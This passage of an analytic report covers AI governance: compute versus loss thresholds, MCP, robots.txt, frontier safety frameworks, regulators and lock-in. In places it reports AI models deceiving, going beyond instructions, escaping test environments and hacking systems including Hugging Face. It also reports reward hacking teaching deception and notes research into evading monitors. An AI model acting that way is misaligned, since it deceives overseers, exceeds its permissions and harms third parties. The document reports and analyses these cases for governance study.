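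Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks made the comparison with 10²⁷, weakens that comparison considerably. If models under 10²⁶ can advance the frontier, then some of the leading models exceed 10²⁵ by less than a factor of ten. Sacks's point about the future is stronger. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs around $14 million. A well-funded start-up can already afford that, and the price will fall. A revenue test like California's would answer most of this objection, because few start-ups take in $500 million a year.

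Both sides' figures would soon be out of date. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, 10²⁵ operations will achieve in early 2028 what 10²⁶ achieves now. Congress would be arguing over about 15 months of coverage, and passing the bill might well take longer than that.

The draft worried safety advocates for other reasons. It would let a court block a model only if the model threatened at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and no other agency could suspend it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A lower threshold for covering models does not improve safety if the powers over those models are weaker. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that passing such a bill now could prevent stronger regulation later. This lock-in argument fits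 the evidence from state referendums that public interest in a subject fades after a vote. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

### OpenAI's proposal to measure prediction instead

If compute no longer tracks ability well, developers and governments need another measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed one candidate, log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads a huge quantity of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Log-perplexity is the average of these losses, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have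 a log-perplexity of 0.69, and one that always gave it 40% would have 0.92.

Pachocki argues that better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities. He published the loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers agree on limits based on loss "and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the current monitoring method, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning.

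The proposal has an advantage over a compute threshold. When a developer finds a way to train a better predictor with the same compute, the loss falls. A loss threshold would therefore have caught much of the recent progress that the 10²⁶ threshold missed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old pace, OpenAI would have taken 11 months to cross the window from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new pace it would take about seven weeks, so developers would have to agree on the milestone well before the first of them reached it.

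Average loss per token is harder to compare between companies than to track within one. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, cuts it more finely than OpenAI's. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If the first model's tokenizer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, that model's average loss is 0.90. If the second model's tokenizer divides it into 1,300, that model's average is 0.69, and it appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, but the companies would still need a common test text. OpenAI used its own unpublished code as the text. A published text could end up in training data, so a neutral body would probably have to keep the test text secret and run the measurements.

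### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but he argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The first is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The figures below compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary, takes them from Anthropic.

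| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Scores rose from 130 to 140 across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no change in loss.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, explains that developers could change training to make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker. An extreme case is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model.

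His third objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model that can earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in a coding exercise may learn to deceive in other situations too. A loss limit might therefore slow progress but make the remaining progress more dangerous.

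The first objection is well supported, even though the scores come from one of the two companies in the dispute. The second would matter less if outsiders ran the tests, and the third is plausible, but nobody has measured its size. Pachocki had already said that limits should rest on other measurements as well, so the companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan wants to track loss alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had also proposed tracking how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its compute. These measurements relate more directly to what people fear than loss does, but most of them require access to a company's internal records.

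### Progress under a fixed loss

The capability allowed by a fixed loss limit would also rise over time, because developers would keep improving post-training. Ivanov tried to estimate how fast in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the base-model loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, which had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He then fitted an equation to predict a finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date.

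For models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over roughly the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Measuring loss on web pages instead of code hardly changed the result, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's use of code.

Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave the same way. He doubts this estimate would hold once a cap was in force. Progress could be faster than he estimates because companies would move their best researchers to reinforcement learning, or slower if reinforcement learning brings diminishing returns when the underlying model cannot improve.

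By similar arithmetic, a compute cap would slow progress by about the same amount. If efficiency improves sixfold a year while the compute in the largest runs grows four- or fivefold, as it did for some years, efficiency accounts for between 53% and 56% of progress, and a fixed compute limit would not affect that share. These figures come from different sets of models, so the close agreement is partly luck. Kaplan's article also suggests that better algorithms now account for most of the progress, in which case a compute cap would slow it by much less than half.

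### Capability indices

The index in Ivanov's equation comes from the same work as the sixfold estimate. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, much as chess ratings do for players and puzzles. Each benchmark also has a slope, which is how quickly scores rise once models reach its level. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores near chance, and one far above it scores close to 100%. Because the benchmarks' levels overlap, they could link about 40 benchmarks and compare around 200 models, including models that had never taken the same test.

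Unlike loss, an index like this covers all of training. But developers can train a model to do well on benchmarks without making it better at other things, and a score depends on how the tester runs the model. A developer knows a model's compute before training and its loss during pretraining, but can't get its capability score until the model is finished. By then the developer has paid for the training, and someone may already have stolen the weights.

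Loss and the indices also differ on when progress sped up. The best score on the index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. OpenAI's loss showed almost no such change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, though a change of tokenizer may make the comparison less reliable. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and little else before 2026.

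The reverse happened in 2026, when loss fell much faster but two capability indices showed no such break. METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anyone who had relied on a single measure would have missed one of the two accelerations.

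### Which measure early adoption would favour

A measure of AI progress has increasing returns only if different users' results are comparable, and compute, loss and the Epoch index differ greatly in this respect. Laws in the EU, California and New York already use compute, and developers keep records of it to comply with them. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves within two weeks of each other, but they used different tokenizers, so neither company yet benefits much from the other's figures. The Epoch index covers the most models, and outsiders can extend it without a developer's permission, but no state has written it into law.

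Early adoption would therefore favour compute in legislation, because a new bill can copy an existing definition. In voluntary agreements between companies, it would favour loss, which developers already measure and can calculate for any old model they have kept. Kaplan's other measures would be harder to adopt, since companies would first have to agree on what counts as evading a monitor or speeding up research. The measures that are easiest to report are thus likely to be adopted first, although they are the least closely related to the dangers people want to control.

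A measure with an early lead need not keep it, because a measure is easy to replace. A developer can retest its old models in a few days and publish a new series. A promise tied to a particular value is harder to change. If companies bargained for months over a limit of 0.70, each would suspect any rival that proposed a new scale of trying to loosen the limit. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also argues against relying on one number, and says that the share of development work done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

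### The Model Context Protocol

Standards that connect products have spread much faster than measures of risk. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a free specification for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Without a common format, ten AI applications that each use the same hundred tools may need 1,000 separate connectors. A common format reduces that to 110, because each application and each tool needs only one adapter. Each new tool that adopts the format makes it more useful to every application, so the returns to adoption are unusually clear.

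OpenAI adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft committed to it within about two months. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that oversees shared software. By then developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, which are programs that give models access to tools. Sharing ownership removed competitors' strongest reason to reject the protocol, and JVC had gained allies for VHS in a similar way.

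MCP would still be fairly easy to replace. An MCP server is often a thin layer on top of an interface that the tool's owner already maintains for other software. A coding agent can quickly write a new layer for another protocol, and an application can support two protocols at once. Users have invested most in their tools, so a better protocol could displace MCP much as Underwood's typewriter displaced Remington's while typists kept the same keyboard. Because MCP is widely adopted, it would probably survive a slightly better competitor, but probably not a much better one.

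The 2025 versions of the protocol's specification also recommend, for safety, that a person always be able to refuse a model's request to use a tool. The protocol cannot check whether anyone is reviewing these requests. When models made one or two requests in a conversation, a user could read each of them. An agent that works for days may make thousands, and many users will approve them all in advance. The recommendation could remain in every future version of the specification even after people stop following it.

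Old versions may also stay in use. The first version gave remote servers no standard way to check who was allowed to use them, and a revision in March 2025 added one. Revising the specification does not update servers that are already running, so a neglected server stays unchanged until its operator updates it, like the web servers that kept offering export-grade keys.

### robots.txt

The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, after some crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) had overloaded websites. A site's owner puts a text file at a fixed address, listing crawlers by name and the pages each should leave alone. Each crawler's operator decides whether to comply. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued a formal specification only in 2022, with a warning that the rules are not a form of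 access control.

The robots.txt convention worked well for decades because site owners and search engines both gained from it. Search engines needed pages to index and sent visitors back to the sites, so their operators had a reason to keep the owners' goodwill. A company that copies an article to train a model, or to answer a question directly, may send hardly anyone back. From 2023, many owners added lines to their robots.txt files to refuse AI crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot.

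The robots.txt format, which dates from 1994, is poorly suited to controlling how AI companies use web pages. It identifies crawlers by name, so a site owner who refuses every known AI crawler has not refused new ones. Refusing all crawlers by default would solve that, but the owner would then have to list every search engine and archive they want to allow. The format also does not distinguish between uses of a page. In 2023 Google worked around this by introducing Google-Extended, a crawler name that belongs to no separate crawler. A site that refuses it stays in Google's search results but keeps its pages out of the training of some Google AI models. AI agents raise a further problem, because some companies hold that the file does not apply when a program fetches a page at a user's request.

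Others have since added rules on top of the robots.txt convention. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to obey robots.txt when they crawl the web. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers. This enforces restrictions that site owners can only request through robots.txt. An IETF working group is drafting a vocabulary that would let site owners allow some uses and refuse others, and they could put these statements in the same file. This layering makes the file very likely to last. It takes almost no effort to keep, nobody owns it, and each addition gives crawler operators another reason to read it.

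MCP needs no outside enforcement, because a developer who abandons it alone loses access to other people's tools. A crawler operator who ignores robots.txt, however, gets more data and loses only goodwill unless a court or a company like Cloudflare intervenes. A developer that broke one of the proposed limits on loss would likewise gain an advantage over those that kept to it, so wide adoption alone would not make such a limit hold.

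## AI safety commitments and public bodies since 2023

Since 2023, AI developers have promised to hold back models they cannot make safe, although a company that keeps such a promise when its competitors don't may fall behind them. Most of these promises appear in safety frameworks, which are published policies that specify the safeguards required for each dangerous capability. Publishing a framework has become normal among the leading developers and compulsory in some places, but the promises in the frameworks have been much less stable.

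### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The policy called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, because nobody yet knew what models at those levels would require. Anthropic (2026) has since explained that it also hoped other companies would copy the policy and legislators would draw on it.

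Both hopes came true. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies at an AI summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks of their own. By March 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted a framework, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

A safety framework takes little effort to write, and each new one made the companies without one look more careless. This pressure can spread the practice without improving it, because a company can satisfy its critics with a document that promises very little. But the companies that signed the Seoul commitments made a substantial promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

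### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise in its own policy, which it described as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards didn't keep up with its models' capabilities. But the promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version went further and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections. This exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund observe that many people thought the promise was binding.

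Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. It also turned some safeguards that Anthropic had promised to adopt by itself into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these was security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected its models to pass the thresholds clearly, which would help persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, the models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long trial in a real laboratory was also inconclusive, and by the time such a trial ends, stronger models are available. Meanwhile, the federal government had turned its attention from safety to competitiveness. Anthropic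 also feared that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers the highest security level it defines for model weights currently impossible to achieve.

The main argument was that if Anthropic paused and other developers did not, less careful companies might take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that the old policy had discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

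These reasons are plausible, but they all support the course that suited Anthropic commercially. The company also rewrote the policy before it reached the levels at which the promise would have been most expensive to keep, so nobody found out whether it would have paused. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely.

Anthropic's models were getting close to at least one threshold in its old policy. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned AI. Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, for AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace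 into one year. Anthropic may soon reach that threshold too, judging by METR's October estimate of the company's pace, although METR used a slightly different baseline.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built. Its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, have covered the relevant models since May 2025. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic commits to maintaining these protections whatever its competitors do. But in the month it activated ASL-3, it amended the policy so that its security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders.

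The new version also added some duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that judges the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress. Pausing would have meant large losses for Anthropic and attracted wide attention. Anthropic would lose much less by publishing a report that calls the risk too high and then carrying on.

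Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other developers will weaken their frameworks without becoming more transparent. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders reacted more harshly. They thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything.

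Anthropic issued eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026. Anthropic can revise its policy without public notice or debate, which the National Institutes of Health cannot do with its DNA guidelines. But in April Anthropic gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to have no financial stake in the company. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

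### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that a revision lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the same revision, OpenAI no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capabilities, and also during development for models with "Critical" capabilities. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

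In August 2026 the framework nonetheless led OpenAI to stop some of its work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold.

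OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A spokesperson said customers would not pay for this directly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). That left OpenAI and its investors to bear the cost and the delays to research.

It is hard to tell how much credit the framework deserves. OpenAI cites its agents' July attack on Hugging Face as another reason for slowing down, and a company that had just had such an embarrassing failure might have stopped even without a written policy. But Astra had no part in the attack. The 2023 framework gave staff a definition of a Critical model and a planned response, and both were still usable for a model far more capable than any that existed when it was written. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1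 September, and the company released GPT-6 Astra that month.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI was giving up a valuable product, since the model was likely a major improvement at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But the loss was temporary, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

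Jain's reasons concerned the model's behaviour, not the dangerous abilities covered by the framework's thresholds. The decision is therefore better evidence of a norm against releasing deceptive models, at least at OpenAI, than of compliance with a written rule. OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests itself, so outsiders can't tell how close earlier models came to failing. They may learn more in future, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR and three other organisations would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside.

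### Moonshot's filtered training data

The developer of an open-weight model has to build any restraint into the weights. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

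Users can still train the missing skills back in. Moonshot accepted a somewhat weaker model and could decide differently next time. Its choice suggests that concern about misuse has spread beyond the companies that wrote the first frameworks, though one release does not establish a norm.

### From voluntary practice to legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, choose safeguards and protect unreleased model weights. They must follow this framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

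But SB 53 puts few requirements on what developers promise in their frameworks. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change. SB 53 therefore makes the practice of publishing frameworks more durable, but not the promises in them.

In another case of layering, companies have begun to separate the documents the law requires from the policies they choose for themselves. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover its duties in California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. According to the new framework, the two documents may define catastrophic risk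 differently, and only the governance framework depends on the compute thresholds in the law. The separation makes sense for a company that faces fines if it breaks a promise in the legal document, but it also means the more ambitious promises are probably in the document the company can most easily change.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the simplest way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

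A version of the promise to pause survives in the EU code, even though Anthropic removed it from its own policy. The company still decides which risks are acceptable, so the promise may be easy to keep. But the AI Office can now ask for the reasoning behind a decision to proceed, which nobody outside the company could demand under the voluntary policy.

### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The British institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money, and it tests models that developers agree to share. It kept working after Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, and the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers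 such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had been closely linked to President Biden's executive order on AI, but it survived when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with people who had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre's new tasks included helping American companies resist burdensome foreign rules and evaluating foreign models. That autumn it published a critical assessment of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

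Much of the testing continued under the new names. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to their models. In September 2025, both companies described weaknesses the two institutes had helped them find, including a way for an attacker to take control of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The institutes' form changed more than their effect, at least for work on weapons and hacking, but work on bias fared worse. Because the institutes were given new priorities rather than replaced, this was a case of conversion rather than displacement.

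Taxpayers fund both bodies, and developers contribute staff time and early access to their models. Neither began with a statute of its own, so ministers could rename, redirect or close them without asking legislators. Lewis's figures suggest that agencies without a statute are less secure.

### American access to models before release

Developers' duty to report on their largest models ended when Trump revoked the Biden order. Seventeen months later, in June 2026, a Trump executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order specified that it did not create any licensing requirement.

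The government's actions that summer gave developers reason to treat access as not fully voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

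In this case the rule has more influence than its legal force suggests. A developer may legally decline to share a model, but it knows that the government has already taken two models off the market for 19 days. The arrangement delays developers' sales. Early access lets officials test dangerous models before the public can use them, but it is hard to tell how well they do this. The administration refused to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The arrangement also depends on one administration's willingness to use its powers this way, and a later president could revoke the order or choose not to use the export controls.

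The government thus still wanted advance knowledge of powerful models after it repealed the rule that first provided it. States also later adopted many of the measures in Freitas-Groff's data that had been narrowly defeated. Opponents who once dismissed a repealed rule's purpose may later adopt it, though probably not in a form the rule's supporters would have chosen.

### New powers and postponed rules in the EU

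On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

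The Commission plans to use these powers to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps this month, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Act could remain fully in force without covering some of the most dangerous things developers do, because its drafters expected most harm to come from models on the market.

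Other parts of the Act have been delayed. Its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because standards bodies had not finished the technical specifications that companies would need to comply. Businesses had also complained about the cost, and European politicians were worried about falling behind America and China. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

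The legislators who passed the Act in 2024 treated its rules on general-purpose models and its rules on high-risk systems as urgent, but only the general-purpose rules took effect on time. Those rules apply to a small number of wealthy companies, most of which signed a code that was ready within a year. The high-risk rules, which have never applied, cover many thousands of businesses and depended on standards that did not exist.

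### Survival, effect and cost by item

| | Form at the end of 2026 | Effect so far | Who pays | What dislodged or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Common, and a legal duty in California | Outsiders can see the policies and most changes | Developers, but not much | Nothing yet |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Gone from its policy, similar promise in the EU code | Never tested | Nobody, since Anthropic did not pause | Competition, ambiguous tests, little federal action |
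| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Still in use | Anthropic | A narrower definition of the threat |
| OpenAI's rules for Critical models | In force, with a revision planned | Slowed work on Astra | OpenAI, in time and computing power | New abilities that the 2023 text did not fully address |
| Moonshot's data filtering | Used in one release | Modest drop in hacking skill | Moonshot | Users can retrain the model |
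| UK and US institutes | Renamed | Security testing continues, work on bias has shrunk | Taxpayers and developers | New political priorities |
| US advance notice of powerful models | Reporting duty revoked, voluntary access since June 2026 | Officials have delayed releases | Developers, in lost sales | A change of president |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | In force | Possible first investigations | Developers and the EU | Nothing yet, but the research exemption is in dispute |
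| EU rules on high-risk uses | Postponed | None yet | Businesses that prepared early | Late standards and worries about competitiveness |

### Constituencies and competition

Pierson's theory of politics implies that early rules create groups with an interest in keeping them. Once a company has hired compliance staff and built monitoring systems, it gains less from repeal and has more reason to want its rivals to bear the same costs. Evaluators such as METR also acquire paid work, expertise and reputations that depend on continued testing.

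OpenAI's recent proposals are consistent with this. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to enact safety and security requirements for frontier developers and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. OpenAI has also offered to develop industry standards with other leading developers, with or without government support. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported calls for a slower pace in September, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company can ask for regulation and still lobby for a weak version, as Anthropic's draft federal bill showed, but neither company is trying to end the practice of testing models and publishing the results.

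The opposing view is that competition leads companies and countries to abandon rules because each fears that others will move ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments giving up safety oversight in the hope of winning an AI race. He thinks this is a mistake because a country that deregulates gets a brief lead at best, while the added dangers last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that well-designed rules can help innovation, though much of his evidence comes from environmental regulation.

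Abiri's objections may be sound but still do little to stop governments and companies from acting on the fear. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 after state officials of both parties protested. State governments had an interest in keeping their powers, which shows that people can have reason to defend a rule even if they care little about its subject.

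The events since 2023 fit a combination of the two views. Competition has most weakened promises that would burden a company later, to a degree that depends on what its rivals do, such as the promise to pause. It has had much less effect on practices that take little effort and on safeguards that a company has already built. The histories of DNA research and encryption also fit this pattern.

OpenAI's pauses are the main exception, since they were expensive and came during intense competition. The attack on Hugging Face may partly explain them. After an incident, a company that does not slow down risks losing customers and inviting regulation, so competition also gives it a reason to slow down. If this is right, safety frameworks will have the most influence in the months after an incident. A framework prepared in advance would still be useful then, because staff would not have to agree on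 a response during a crisis.

### The limits of a three-year record

The two institutes' survival for three years is weak evidence that they will last. Even if each had an independent 6% chance of closing each year, the rate at which young New Deal bodies closed, there would be about a 69% chance that both survived three years (0.94⁶ ≈ 0.69). There is even less evidence on newer rules, since SB 53 has been in force for 11 months and the Commission has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for four.

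There are too few cases to separate causes. Anthropic faced strong competitors, an indifferent government and unclear test results at the same time, and any of these might have been enough to end its promise to pause. OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in the same month, the framework and the Hugging Face attack. Companies also write most of the published accounts of these decisions, and a developer that quietly releases a model it should have held back has no reason to disclose that.

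The American presidency has changed hands only once in this period. The revocation of the Biden order and the renaming of the institute might reflect a lasting shift towards competitiveness or the preferences of one administration. The same administration has since intervened in releases more forcefully than its predecessor did. Another change of president would help to distinguish these explanations, but the next presidential election is not until November 2028.

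## Whether more capable AI changes what persists

Nearly all the evidence comes from a world in which people write, enforce and eventually forget the rules. State laws often last because nobody bothers to repeal them, and QWERTY lasts partly because retraining a typist takes about a hundred hours. AI that surpasses the best experts at nearly everything would not have these human limits. Some philosophers and AI researchers think it could make rules and values far more durable than ever, but existing AI is already making some standards easier to abandon.

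### An AI that enforces a fixed constitution

The best-known argument for greater durability is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly the kind of AI that would begin the more capable regime. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

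This differs from the usual sense of lock-in, a state that is hard to leave. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill adopts the definition given above and offers some reasons for preferring it. A society whose rulers could relax its laws tomorrow but never will is a central example of what people mean by lock-in, even though the rulers are not trapped. A society could also be locked into a cycle of booms and busts in which no single state lasts. On this definition, it could count as lock-in if America rather than China came to dominate the world, even if America later changed all its laws, because the range of likely futures would have narrowed. MacAskill admits that "notable" and "much less" are matters of degree, so there is no sharp line between lock-in and other path dependence.

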